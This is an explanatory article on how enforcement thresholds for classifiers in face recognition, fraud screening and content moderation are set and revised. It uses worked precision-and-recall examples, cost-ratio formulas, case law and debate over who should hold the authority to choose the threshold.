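# Who sets the threshold in AI-assisted enforcement, and how often it should be revised

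## What an enforcement threshold does

Banks screen payments for money laundering, police forces compare faces in a crowd with lists of wanted people, and social media companies search posts for hate speech and fraud. None of them can examine every case by hand, so they use a classifier, a program that gives each case a score, usually after learning from past examples. The organisation acts only on cases that score at or above a chosen cut-off, called the enforcement threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many violations the organisation finds and how many innocent people it troubles, even if the classifier stays the same.

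### Scores and thresholds

A score is the number a classifier gives a case to express how likely a violation is, or how similar two things are. Face recognition software turns a face into a numerical template and compares it with others in a database to produce what Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology calls a "similarity score". Content moderation scores are closer to confidence levels. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to its content classifier, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The model scored the frame 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flagged it only for violence.

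A flag, called an "alert" in bank monitoring, is the system's selection of a case for action or for human review. The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags a case. A flag therefore depends on both the model's score and where someone chose to set the threshold. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, separates the model's prediction from the decision to act on it. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers.

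It is risky to read scores as probabilities, even though they often look like them. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that about 20% of cases scored 0.2 really are violations, but calibration is not guaranteed. Scales also vary. The payments company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99, while scores in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, run into the thousands. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, told developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. A manager who sets a threshold of 0.8 on an uncalibrated score therefore can't assume that cases scoring 0.8 are 80% likely to be violations, and needs a test to find out how likely they are.

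### The two errors

A false positive is a flagged case with no violation or true match. A false negative is a violation or true match that the system did not flag. *Classification*, from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, illustrates both with Content ID, the YouTube system that scans uploaded videos for copyrighted music. A false positive is a lawful fair-use video classed as infringing, and a false negative is an infringing video that the system lets through. Tuning the system to reduce one type of error will often increase the other. False positives harm uploaders and false negatives harm rights holders, which is why the Tow Center sees "an essential value judgment" in the tuning.

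The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The tests used about 180,000 reference images, with 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among them and 3,914 searches for people whose photograph was not. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns the closest faces, so each search for an absent person would produce a list of wrong people. A threshold makes it possible for a search to return nobody.

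| Threshold | Right person missed, when present | Wrong person returned, when the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The trade-off between finding more people and adding false matches varies greatly along this table. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds another 5.5% of the people who are there, with almost no added false matches. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds only another 0.3% and adds false matches in nearly a fifth of the other searches. These were mostly good photographs, and the laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality, so a threshold that suits them may not suit a blurred still from a shop camera.

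### A worked example

A hypothetical organisation receives 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are violations. The base rate, the share of cases that are violations, is therefore 1%. The organisation is considering two thresholds for the same classifier. At threshold A, the lower one, the classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent cases. At threshold B, it catches 50% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent cases.

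| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 500 |
| Innocent cases flagged | 1,980 | 198 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | about 29% | about 72% |

Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Going from A to B spares 1,782 innocent cases but misses 300 more violations, so about six innocent cases are spared for each additional violation missed. The choice depends on how many false positives the organisation judges to be as bad as one false negative. A is better if that number is above about six, and B is better if it is lower. A bank that delays a payment for an hour and a police force that stops someone in the street could reasonably choose differently, even with identical classifiers.

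Many people find A's precision surprising. A threshold that wrongly flags only 2% of innocent cases sounds accurate, and yet seven in ten of its flags are wrong. The reason is that there are 99 innocent cases for every violation, and 2% of a very large group outnumbers 80% of a small one. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the share of innocent cases wrongly flagged and *b* for the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

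Now halve the base rate, so that only 500 of the 100,000 cases are violations. Threshold A flags 400 of them along with 1,990 innocent cases, and its precision falls to about 17%. B's falls to about 56%. The model and the thresholds are exactly as they were, and there are simply fewer violations to find. (Change of this kind over time is one form of drift.)

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse in published police figures. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Precision is a share of the alerts, while the false positive rate divides the ten false alerts by the more than three million faces scanned, a total given in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The British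 Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That false positive rate is also about 0.0003%, but the precision was zero. A single alert is far too little to measure anything by, but the two cases show that a tiny false positive rate does not indicate how far to trust an alert.

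It is also unclear from the station figures whether the cameras missed wanted people or none walked past. Recall is hard to measure in live use because nobody has a list of the violations the system missed. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) avoided this problem by sending people whose identities the researchers already knew, mostly actors and police cadets, past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 0.6, the NEC software recognised them 89% of the time.

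### Automatic action, referral and the review band

The simplest use of a threshold is to trigger action automatically. By default, Stripe blocks any payment that scores 75 or more, according to its *Transaction risk prevention*. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day, and according to its *How technology detects violations*, software working alone makes most of those removals. When action is automatic, a false positive causes harm immediately, and a correction may come too late to help. If Stripe blocks an honest customer, the shop can put that customer on an allow list, but Stripe does not then retry the payment.

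A flag can instead refer the case to a person. On 18 March 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran live face recognition in Wood Green, north London, with a watchlist of 17,338 images and a threshold of 0.64. The cameras saw an estimated 31,360 faces and produced 22 alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists two of these as false; officers made ten arrests and took no action in eleven cases. Because a person checks each flag, organisations can set a lower threshold if they have enough staff to check the extra flags. An older report on face search by NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between searches where examiners look through perhaps dozens of candidate images and searches where a high threshold keeps the list very short.

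A third design uses two thresholds with a review band between them. Stripe, for example, blocks payments that score 75 or above and passes those below 65, and merchants on a suitable plan can have staff review those from 65 to 74. The designer must also decide what happens to a case while it awaits review. Stripe lets the payment through. If it held the payment instead, reaching the lower threshold would already trigger an automatic action.

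An organisation can combine thresholds A and B by acting automatically on every case at or above B and sending the cases between A and B to reviewers. The reviewers receive 2,082 cases, of which 300, about one in seven, are violations. If they never make a mistake, the organisation catches all 800 violations that A would catch and wrongly acts on only 198 innocent cases. That is better than either threshold alone, but it requires 2,082 reviews, and no human looks at the 198 innocent cases before the organisation acts on them.

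### Why a human reviewer does not make the threshold harmless

Even where a person makes the final decision, the threshold limits which errors can be corrected, because reviewers can only correct the ones they see. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform where reviewers see only the posts that the algorithm admits for review. Their verdicts also train the classifier, so it learns only from posts it has already selected. At threshold B, 500 violations reach no reviewer, so recall cannot exceed 50%, however careful the reviewers are.

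The review can itself harm innocent people whom the system flags. An officer may stop them in the street. In a search of stored photographs, a false match could make someone a potential suspect in an investigation, according to the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that a false alert can also leave a record that a person on the watchlist was somewhere they had never been.

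Reviewers also miss some false matches. Operators check the matches from stored-photograph searches before investigators receive them, but the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology links that technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. One arrest is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

The threshold can also affect which groups attract police attention. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance in false matches between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.6 and above, but at 0.58 and 0.56 false matches became more common and affected more Black subjects than Asian or White ones. In live use, eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force's report, quoted by the BBC, calls this a very small sample and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair for these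 ten alerts. However carefully officers handle each alert, they don't change whom the system flags.

### The same number on another model

A threshold applies only to one version of one model. The National Physical Laboratory has now tested four face recognition algorithms on material from the same collection of images and video, and their scoring scales are almost unrelated.

| Algorithm | Threshold | Right person found | False matches | Test |
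|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC NeoFace | 0.6 | 89% | 0.017% | Live video, watchlist of 10,000 |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 55 | 89% | 0.017% | Live video, watchlist of 18,000 |
| Cognitec | 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | Still photos, 180,000 references |
| Idemia | 3,500 | 100% | 0.0% | Still photos, 180,000 references |

A rule that police must use a threshold of "at least 0.6" is close to meaningless unless it names the software. NEC's 0.6 and Corsight's 55 amount to nearly the same policy. At an apparently stricter 0.70, Cognitec's software returned a wrong person in a third of the searches where it should have returned nobody. Some of that gap between Cognitec and NEC comes from the much larger database and the different task. Idemia is a fairer comparison because it was tested on the same photographs as Cognitec, and it made no errors of either kind at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981.

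Even on one model, the same threshold produces more false alerts when the watchlist is longer. The software compares each passing face with every image on the list, so ten times as many images give roughly ten times as many chances of a false match. At a threshold of 0.6, Mansfield put NEC's false alerts at about 1 in 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 images, and about 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.

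Suppliers also replace models. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that customers may need to recalibrate any rules of their own that rely on its scores. A website that set its threshold at 0.8 a year ago may now be enforcing a different standard without having changed that number.

The arithmetic can show what A and B each cost, but not what the cost ratio should be, and the figures it starts from go out of date. Any organisation with a threshold therefore has to decide who has the authority to choose between A and B, and what date or event obliges them to reopen the choice.

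## Who can set the threshold

At least eight kinds of decision-maker could choose between thresholds A and B. The company that sells the classifier could choose through a default setting, or the choice could be made by the technical team that maintains the software, the unit that handles its flags, a named senior official, a regulator, a legislature, an independent board or the people the system affects. Legal scholars who write about government algorithms mostly argue that someone accountable for the choice should make it.

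### The argument for an accountable decision-maker

The argument has three premises: a threshold trades harm to one group against harm to another, trades of that kind are policy, and someone accountable should make policy. If all three are true, someone accountable should set the threshold, or at least decide what it has to achieve.

Raising the threshold usually spares innocent people but lets more violations through, and the victims of those violations are mostly not the people spared. But Idemia's software made no errors across a wide range of thresholds on the National Physical Laboratory's photographs, so a choice within that range harmed nobody, and an engineer could reasonably have made it alone.

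*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that choices between false positives and false negatives "do not have answers in data", which is the basis for treating them as policy. A test can measure how many suspects a police force will miss at a given threshold, but not how many wrongful stops are acceptable to avoid missing one suspect. *Requirement 7*, from Partnership on AI's standards for risk assessment in criminal justice, applies the same reasoning to jail. It says a government whose main goal is to reduce mass incarceration should set its cutoffs so that fewer people fall into the higher risk categories.

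A sceptic can reply that public bodies make many operational choices that shift harm from some people to others, such as where to send patrols, without holding a public consultation on each one. That seems fair, and it suggests that the premise applies more strongly to some thresholds than to others. A threshold that determines which files an auditor opens first is closer to ordinary management than one that determines who stays in jail.

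Accountable people must give reasons for the threshold they choose, and someone else must be able to overrule or remove them, but they need not be elected. This requirement for accountability fits governments best. A shop that picks its own Stripe threshold mostly risks its own sales and its customers' patience, so it can reasonably decide for itself. The requirement applies to a private company when its errors mainly harm other people, as when a platform lets fraudsters advertise.

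### What each candidate knows and stands to lose

| Who chooses | What they know best | Which errors cost them most | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model performs in its own tests | Errors that lose customers | Buyers, through the contract |
| Technical team | Error rates at each threshold | Whichever error its managers measure | Its managers |
| Operating unit | What flagged cases turn out to be | False positives if flags are work, false negatives if flags are leads | Senior managers and auditors |
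| Senior official | The organisation's priorities, budget and legal risks | Errors that become scandals | Ministers or directors, and sometimes courts |
| Regulator | Practice across many organisations | Violations that happen on its watch | The legislature and courts |
| Legislature | What voters will accept | Errors that voters notice | Voters |
| Independent board | The evidence that others supply | Few of either kind | Whoever appoints it |
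| Affected public | What a wrong flag or a missed violation does to people | Both, though different people suffer each | Nobody, unless they choose through representatives |

None of the eight has both the knowledge needed to set the threshold and a balanced stake in the two errors. The people closest to the software know the most about its error rates and are the hardest for outsiders to hold to account.

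### Defaults and procurement

A vendor can set a threshold for thousands of customers without any of them noticing. The best-known case is Amazon's Rekognition, a cloud service that compares faces, which American police departments used in the late 2010s to help identify suspects. Its default threshold was 80%. Amazon's guide suggested about that level for a photo app that finds similar-looking relatives, but recommended 99% or above for many police uses. In 2018 researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union used the default to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. As Mulligan and Bamberger recount, the software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%, and a disproportionate number of the false matches involved African-American and Latino members.

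The test counted only false positives, so it can't show that 99% was the right threshold for police, which also depends on how many real suspects the software would miss at that setting. It does show the results a police department would get if it kept the default setting, which is better suited to sorting family photos. Amazon, which had set that default, announced a one-year pause on police use of its face recognition in June 2020, saying it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. In May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely.

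Mulligan and Bamberger blame the way governments buy software for public bodies' acceptance of thresholds set by vendors. Officials buy classifiers much as they buy other goods, under rules meant to secure a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the purchase. The federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires agencies to consult the public on many of their rules but exempts contracts and agency management. An agency can therefore adopt a threshold built into a product without the public consultation it might need to set the same threshold by regulation.

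Their evidence that agencies know little about what they buy comes largely from an open-records study by the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman. It covered six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies used in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and details of how the developers had built it. Some of the other jurisdictions may have withheld documents, but in most cases the records indicated that the agency had no access to the algorithm.

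Their remedy is "contestable design", meaning software that shows users its built-in value choices and prompts them to engage with those choices. For thresholds, a simple version would be to sell the product without a default. Someone at the agency would then have to enter a number, and someone else could later ask why they chose it.

### Choosing inside the organisation

The technical team can produce a table of error rates for every possible threshold. If a manager tells the team how many false positives are as bad as one false negative, the team can find the best threshold in the table. Without that instruction, the team has to guess or use a convention such as 50%.

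Vague instructions leave the team in almost the same position. The US Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to identify disability claims that are likely to succeed and grant them quickly. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2019) report that the agency's public notice promised fast treatment where the model found a "high degree of probability" of disability. The notice gave no further detail, so whoever turned "high" into a number decided which claimants had to wait. Engstrom and Ho point out that a low threshold could draw staff towards the fast track and lengthen the wait for everyone else.

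The operating unit sees what happens to flagged cases, so it has the best idea of precision, but it rarely sees the violations that the system missed. Its staff have reason to want fewer flags if each one adds to their workload. U.S. Bank, for example, limited its money-laundering alerts based on how many people were available to review them. Staff who use flags as leads want more of them, and British police chiefs lowered a face-search threshold again after forces complained of losing leads.

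Outsiders may also struggle to question an operating unit's choices. The IRS, the US tax authority, has described its use of predictive models as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback during development. Its Taxpayer Advocate, which represents taxpayers' interests inside the agency, argued that policy built into automated systems should go through the same vetting as written instructions. The proposal failed, according to Mulligan and Bamberger.

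Naming a senior official at least gives people someone to question. The First Step Act, a US prison reform law of 2018, did this when it made the Attorney General responsible for a system that sorts federal prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk of committing another crime. But an official is more likely to be blamed for rating a prisoner's risk too low than too high. The mistake is easy to see when a prisoner classed as low risk commits a crime after release, but nobody finds out if a prisoner classed as high risk would have stayed out of trouble. The official therefore has a reason to set the threshold for "high risk" too low. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a similar pressure on judges, who are open to blame when they release someone against a risk tool's recommendation and that person reoffends.

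### Regulators, legislatures and boards

A regulator can compare many organisations and hold competitors to the same standard, so that none of them loses business by being stricter. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set "action levels" for contaminants that food producers cannot wholly avoid, and a producer whose food exceeded the level faced enforcement proceedings.

California's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018), or SB 10, would have divided the task between the legislature and an expert panel. It would have replaced money bail with an assessment of how likely an arrested person was to miss court or commit a new crime. The law defined low risk as "minimal", medium as "moderate" and high as "significant", and left the panel to decide which scores on each assessment tool fell into each category. The state's Chief Justice would have appointed four experts in scoring such tools,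 at least one of whom had to understand bias, and three judicial officers, one of whom would have chaired the panel.

Those cutoffs would have determined whom pretrial staff could release without a judge's review. Staff would have had to release most low-risk people and follow local court rules for medium-risk people. They could not have released anyone classed as high risk, so a court would have had to decide. Combined with certain other facts, such as a recent conviction for a violent felony, the high-risk label would also have created a presumption that no conditions of release would keep the public safe.

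The panel would sensibly have combined people who understood scores with people who understood detention, but its accountability was weaker. The provisions on the panel did not require it to consult the public or give reasons for a cutoff, and words like "moderate" would have allowed almost any cutoff. Human Rights Watch (2018) complained that the first draft court rules under the law also left the categories undefined. The law would, however, have required courts to report twice a year on how many released people missed court or faced new charges. Those figures could have shown some false negatives, but not how many detained people would have come back to court.

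The panel never set a cutoff. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and the law was on hold until the vote. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020) reported that voters overwhelmingly rejected it in November 2020. SB 10 shows how a legislature might divide up the choice, but it provides no evidence about whether the result would have been good.

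A board can also sit inside an agency. Engstrom and Ho consider one made up of senior staff, academics, outside interests such as disability groups or industry, and members from other agencies. It would review algorithmic tools and recommend changes. They see benefits, including a check on whether errors fall unequally, but doubt that a board would justify the scarce technical staff it needs. They would rather require agencies to have people decide a random sample of cases without the algorithm, which would give everyone a baseline for judging it. That baseline would help any of the eight candidates choose a better threshold, but it doesn't settle which candidate should set it.

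### The affected public

People flagged by a system often know things that its designers don't. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery shops that served mainly Muslim East African communities, relying on a system that searched food-stamp transactions for fraud. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. Mulligan and Bamberger, drawing on local newspaper reports, give innocent explanations: women in these communities often shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought a lot at once, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. The shops' customers could have explained this to the department. Consulting them might have shown that one community was bearing the false positives, though raising the threshold would not have corrected the assumption that these patterns indicated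 fraud.

The public seems better placed to say how bad each kind of error is than to choose the threshold itself. People at risk of a wrongful flag want a high threshold, people at risk from violations want a low one, and most responses to a consultation come from whichever group is better organised. Referendums combine too many questions into one vote. The result of California's vote on replacing cash bail doesn't show what voters thought of the risk cutoffs. Many progressive groups that wanted to end cash bail still worried that the new system could jail more people, according to KQED.

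### A number in law, or a rule for deriving it

A threshold is specific to one model. If a legislature convinced by the argument for accountability wrote "0.6" into law, that number would stop making sense when a police force changed supplier.

The law can avoid this by fixing the value judgment and leaving the operator to derive the number. One way is to fix a cost ratio, the number of false positives that count as being as bad as one false negative. Call it *R*. If a case has probability *p* of being a violation, then flagging it carries an expected harm of 1 − *p*, the chance of a false positive. Leaving it alone carries an expected harm of *Rp*. Flagging is the better choice when

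$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+R}$$

With a ratio of 4, the operator should flag any case that is at least 20% likely to be a violation. On a calibrated score, the threshold is 0.2. On any other score, the operator has to test which score corresponds to a 20% chance and repeat the test when the model changes. The legislature doesn't need to know the threshold, because the operator works it out.

The other way is to set a tolerated error rate, such as wrongly flagging no more than 0.2% of innocent cases. The two approaches can lead to different thresholds when the base rate changes, for example if the law sets a cost ratio of 8 and violations then fall by half.

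| Violations per 100,000 cases | Innocent cases spared by choosing B over A | Extra violations missed | Innocent cases spared per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,782 | 300 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 1,791 | 150 | 11.9 |

At first, B spares about six innocent cases for each extra miss, which is fewer than eight, so the operator should use A. After the fall, B spares about twelve, so the operator should switch to B even though nobody has changed the policy. Under the 0.2% limit, the operator would use B throughout.

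A limit on false positives is easier to explain than a cost ratio, and it protects innocent people whatever the crime rate, but it doesn't account for how many violations the system misses. A cost ratio covers both kinds of error, but the operator needs decent estimates of the base rate and recall, which are hard to get. A legislature could reasonably set different ratios for different actions.

Neither approach removes all of the operator's discretion. A police force that wanted a permissive threshold could test its software on sharp, well-lit photographs and then run it on blurred ones. A law of this kind therefore needs someone to check how the threshold was derived, and some AI laws specify a reviewer and how often reviews must take place.

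### Meta's 95% rule for advertisers

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the value judgment that a threshold implies. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 (article included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems rated them at least 95% certain to be committing fraud. It charged likely fraudsters below that level more to win ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids".

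If Meta's scores were calibrated, a 95% threshold implies that wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in business. A high threshold has some justification, since a ban can ruin a small firm that finds its customers on Facebook. The penalty bids also somewhat reduced the harm of leaving a fraudster in place. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the bids were introduced showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, so the policy does not look like a simple way of making money from fraud.

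Other details make it harder to believe that Meta was only weighing harm to honest advertisers against harm to users. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit counted revenue lost by blocking scam ads as well as by blocking honest ads by mistake. A fair weighing of the two errors would not count Meta's lost income from scams as a harm. The documents also suggest that the rules favoured big spenders. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

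Meta disputes this account. Stone said the documents gave a selective view, and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The reporting doesn't establish why Meta picked 95%, but the company's financial interest was large. According to one document, the ads with the clearest signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. According to another, Meta expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion.

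A second Reuters investigation, published in December 2025, suggests that Meta could have caught more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not order its closure.

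On this evidence, an operator that earns money from violations should not choose its own cost ratio. Meta could still derive the threshold as long as someone outside the company sets the ratio and checks the work, since Meta knows its own scores far better than any regulator does.

### When US law requires consultation

A US federal agency can't always set a threshold without consulting the public. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency making a "legislative" rule to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision, but it exempts internal procedures and general statements of policy. To decide whether a rule is legislative, courts look mainly at whether it binds the agency's own staff and whether it substantially alters the rights of people outside the agency. The Act doesn't cover city police forces or private companies.

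*Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) is the closest precedent for an enforcement threshold. It concerned the FDA's action levels for contaminants such as aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. The FDA said the levels were non-binding statements about its own enforcement, but the federal appeals court in Washington found them so precise that they bound the agency in practice, and held that it should have consulted the public. The same court had used similar reasoning in *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), which concerned a table that set a prisoner's expected months in custody from the severity of the offence and a score. The court called the scoring "a purely mechanical operation" with significant consequences.

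Later in 1987 the same court reached the opposite result in *American Hospital Association v. Bowen*. The federal health department had told the private organisations that review Medicare hospital care which kinds of admission to examine, and how many. The court treated these instructions as procedural and required no consultation, because they changed which cases reviewers examined but not the standard for judging hospitals. It said it would have treated a new standard of review, or a presumption against certain operations, differently.

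In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to take action over the drugs used in lethal injections, and it declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to act. A victim of a violation that scores just below the threshold will therefore rarely get a court to order the agency to step in. Some lower courts have made an exception for general enforcement policies, especially mechanical ones, and a fixed threshold might qualify.

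Suppose a federal agency stops payments automatically at threshold B and sends cases between A and B to investigators. Threshold B looks like an action level, because reaching it stops someone's payments. Threshold A looks more like the instructions in *Bowen*, because it determines which files investigators open. On these precedents, B is more likely to need consultation, but nobody could be confident of the result. Engstrom and Ho describe inconsistent rulings. One court required consultation on an environmental model that the agency called just one of many tools, while another required none for agreements in which the same agency promised not to enforce at all.

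Engstrom and Ho think the level of a threshold is "precisely where public participation via notice and comment may be most useful". They are more hesitant about enforcement, where consultation may impede a tool more than improve it, and they warn that consulting on every algorithm would slow governments down. A model may also change after the consultation and before it is deployed. Consulting on the cost ratio would avoid many of these problems. The public could argue about how bad each error is, the agency could keep the score confidential, and a new model would not require a new consultation.

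If a court reviews an agency's reasoning, the agency must show that it considered both false positives and false negatives. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a 1990 case about carbon monoxide monitors in mines, in which the court sent the decision back because the agency had analysed only false negatives.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for consultation. If an algorithm wrongly selects a company for investigation, the company generally can't challenge that choice until the case is over, and courts don't treat the cost of defending itself as a legal injury. Medicaid recipients in Arkansas did persuade a state court in 2018 to stop an algorithm that allocated their hours of home care, but they won because the state had failed to notify people of the change. The court never had to judge the algorithm's quality.

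### Approval instead of reliance on reviewers

Many governments have tried to make algorithms acceptable by keeping a person in charge of each final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such laws and policy documents and found little evidence for their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In the studies Green reviews, people defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it, and when they do override it, they tend to make decisions worse. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. Some of this evidence comes from simulated bail and sentencing decisions, so it may not fully apply to an officer comparing two faces, but it is a good reason not to assume that reviewers will make up for a badly chosen threshold.

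Green also objects that human oversight puts the blame on the wrong people. After a false face match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. If that is right, its precision was about 4%, far below the 29% of threshold A. A detective who trusts such a match makes a mistake, but more senior people decided to give detectives such unreliable matches.

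Green would require an agency to publish a report before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The report would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm's use. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report for discussion at an open meeting and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green favours the same notice-and-comment process that Engstrom and Ho consider too slow for general use. The delay seems easier to justify for a system that can lead to arrest than for one that sorts paperwork.

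Requiring approval before adoption doesn't fully control thresholds, because an operator can change one without buying anything new. If a council approved a system on the understanding that it would flag 198 innocent cases, later changing the threshold from B to A would raise that to 1,980. To prevent this, the council would have to approve an error rate or a cost ratio along with the software, and require the department to seek approval again before exceeding it.

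## Setting and testing the first value

An organisation setting a threshold for the first time can work in this order:

1. State the harm that each kind of error does, and who bears it.
2. Agree a cost ratio.
3. Derive the threshold from the ratio.
4. Check whether staff can handle the flags that the threshold produces.
5. Test cases on both sides of the threshold.
6. Have a named person sign it off.

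The cost ratio should come before the staffing check. An organisation that starts from the number of flags its staff can review sets a threshold without deciding how many violations it can accept missing. U.S. Bank worked that way for years, and its parent company later faced criminal charges.

### Harms and the cost ratio

Suppose a bank that screens card payments for fraud is choosing between thresholds A and B. When it blocks an honest payment, the customer may have to leave their shopping at the till, and the bank has to pay someone to deal with the complaint. When it misses a fraud, either the bank or the customer loses the money. Writing down who bears each harm is useful because organisations notice their own losses first. A bank that refunds victims has a reason to care about every fraud it misses, while one that can leave the loss with the customer may care more about complaints.

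If the bank puts the harm of a wrongly blocked payment at $30 and the harm of a missed fraud at $300, its cost ratio is 10. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples of costs that aren't money. Where no money figure is credible, the people deciding can ask themselves whether they would stop five innocent people in the street to find one wanted person, and then whether they would stop ten, or twenty. The number at which they start to refuse is their cost ratio.

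They only have to agree on whether it is above about 5.9, where A is the better choice, or below, where B is. A committee whose members say 8, 10 and 20 can choose A without agreeing on a figure, but if members say 3 and 10, they have to settle their disagreement first.

### From the ratio to a threshold

A cost ratio of *R* puts the threshold at 1/(1 + *R*). Elkan's version of this rule keeps the two costs separate, as $C_{FP}$ for a false positive and $C_{FN}$ for a false negative. If a case has probability *p* of being a violation, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging costs no more than leaving the case alone when

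$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

For the bank this is 30/330 = 1/11, or about 0.09. The bank should therefore block some payments that are ten times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. In the full formula, $C_{FP}$ becomes the extra cost of flagging an innocent case rather than leaving it alone, and $C_{FN}$ becomes the extra cost of leaving a violation alone rather than flagging it. It is easy to count the same amount twice. If a bank enters a $300 loss for missing a fraud and also a $300 gain for stopping one, its threshold falls from 9% to 5%. Elkan advises measuring everything from one baseline, the situation before the decision.

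Using a single threshold also means treating every miss as equally bad. In Elkan's example, refusing an honest card payment costs a bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving an honest one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if it is at least 40% likely to be fraudulent. The threshold is about 15% for a $100 payment and about 4% for a $1,000 payment. An organisation whose cases differ this much in importance needs several thresholds, or a formula instead of a fixed number.

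All of this assumes calibrated scores. One common reason for poor calibration is that developers train classifiers on samples with far more violations than occur in practice. If half of the training cases were violations but only 1% of real cases are, a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 1%. Elkan's correction for this converts a probability of 1/11 to a score of about 0.91. A bank that set its threshold at 0.09 without this correction would block payments with as little as a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fraudulent.

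The correction works only if the share of violations is the sole difference between the training cases and real ones. It is safer to test which score corresponds to the target probability, as Elkan suggests for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme scores. The free machine-learning library scikit-learn can do part of this work with a tool that tunes a threshold to the costs the user enters.

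### What A and B cost

Total costs for the bank's 100,000 payments depend heavily on how bad a missed fraud is.

| | Missed fraud costs $300 (ratio 10) | Missed fraud costs $150 (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | $119,400 | $89,400 |
| Threshold B | $155,940 | $80,940 |

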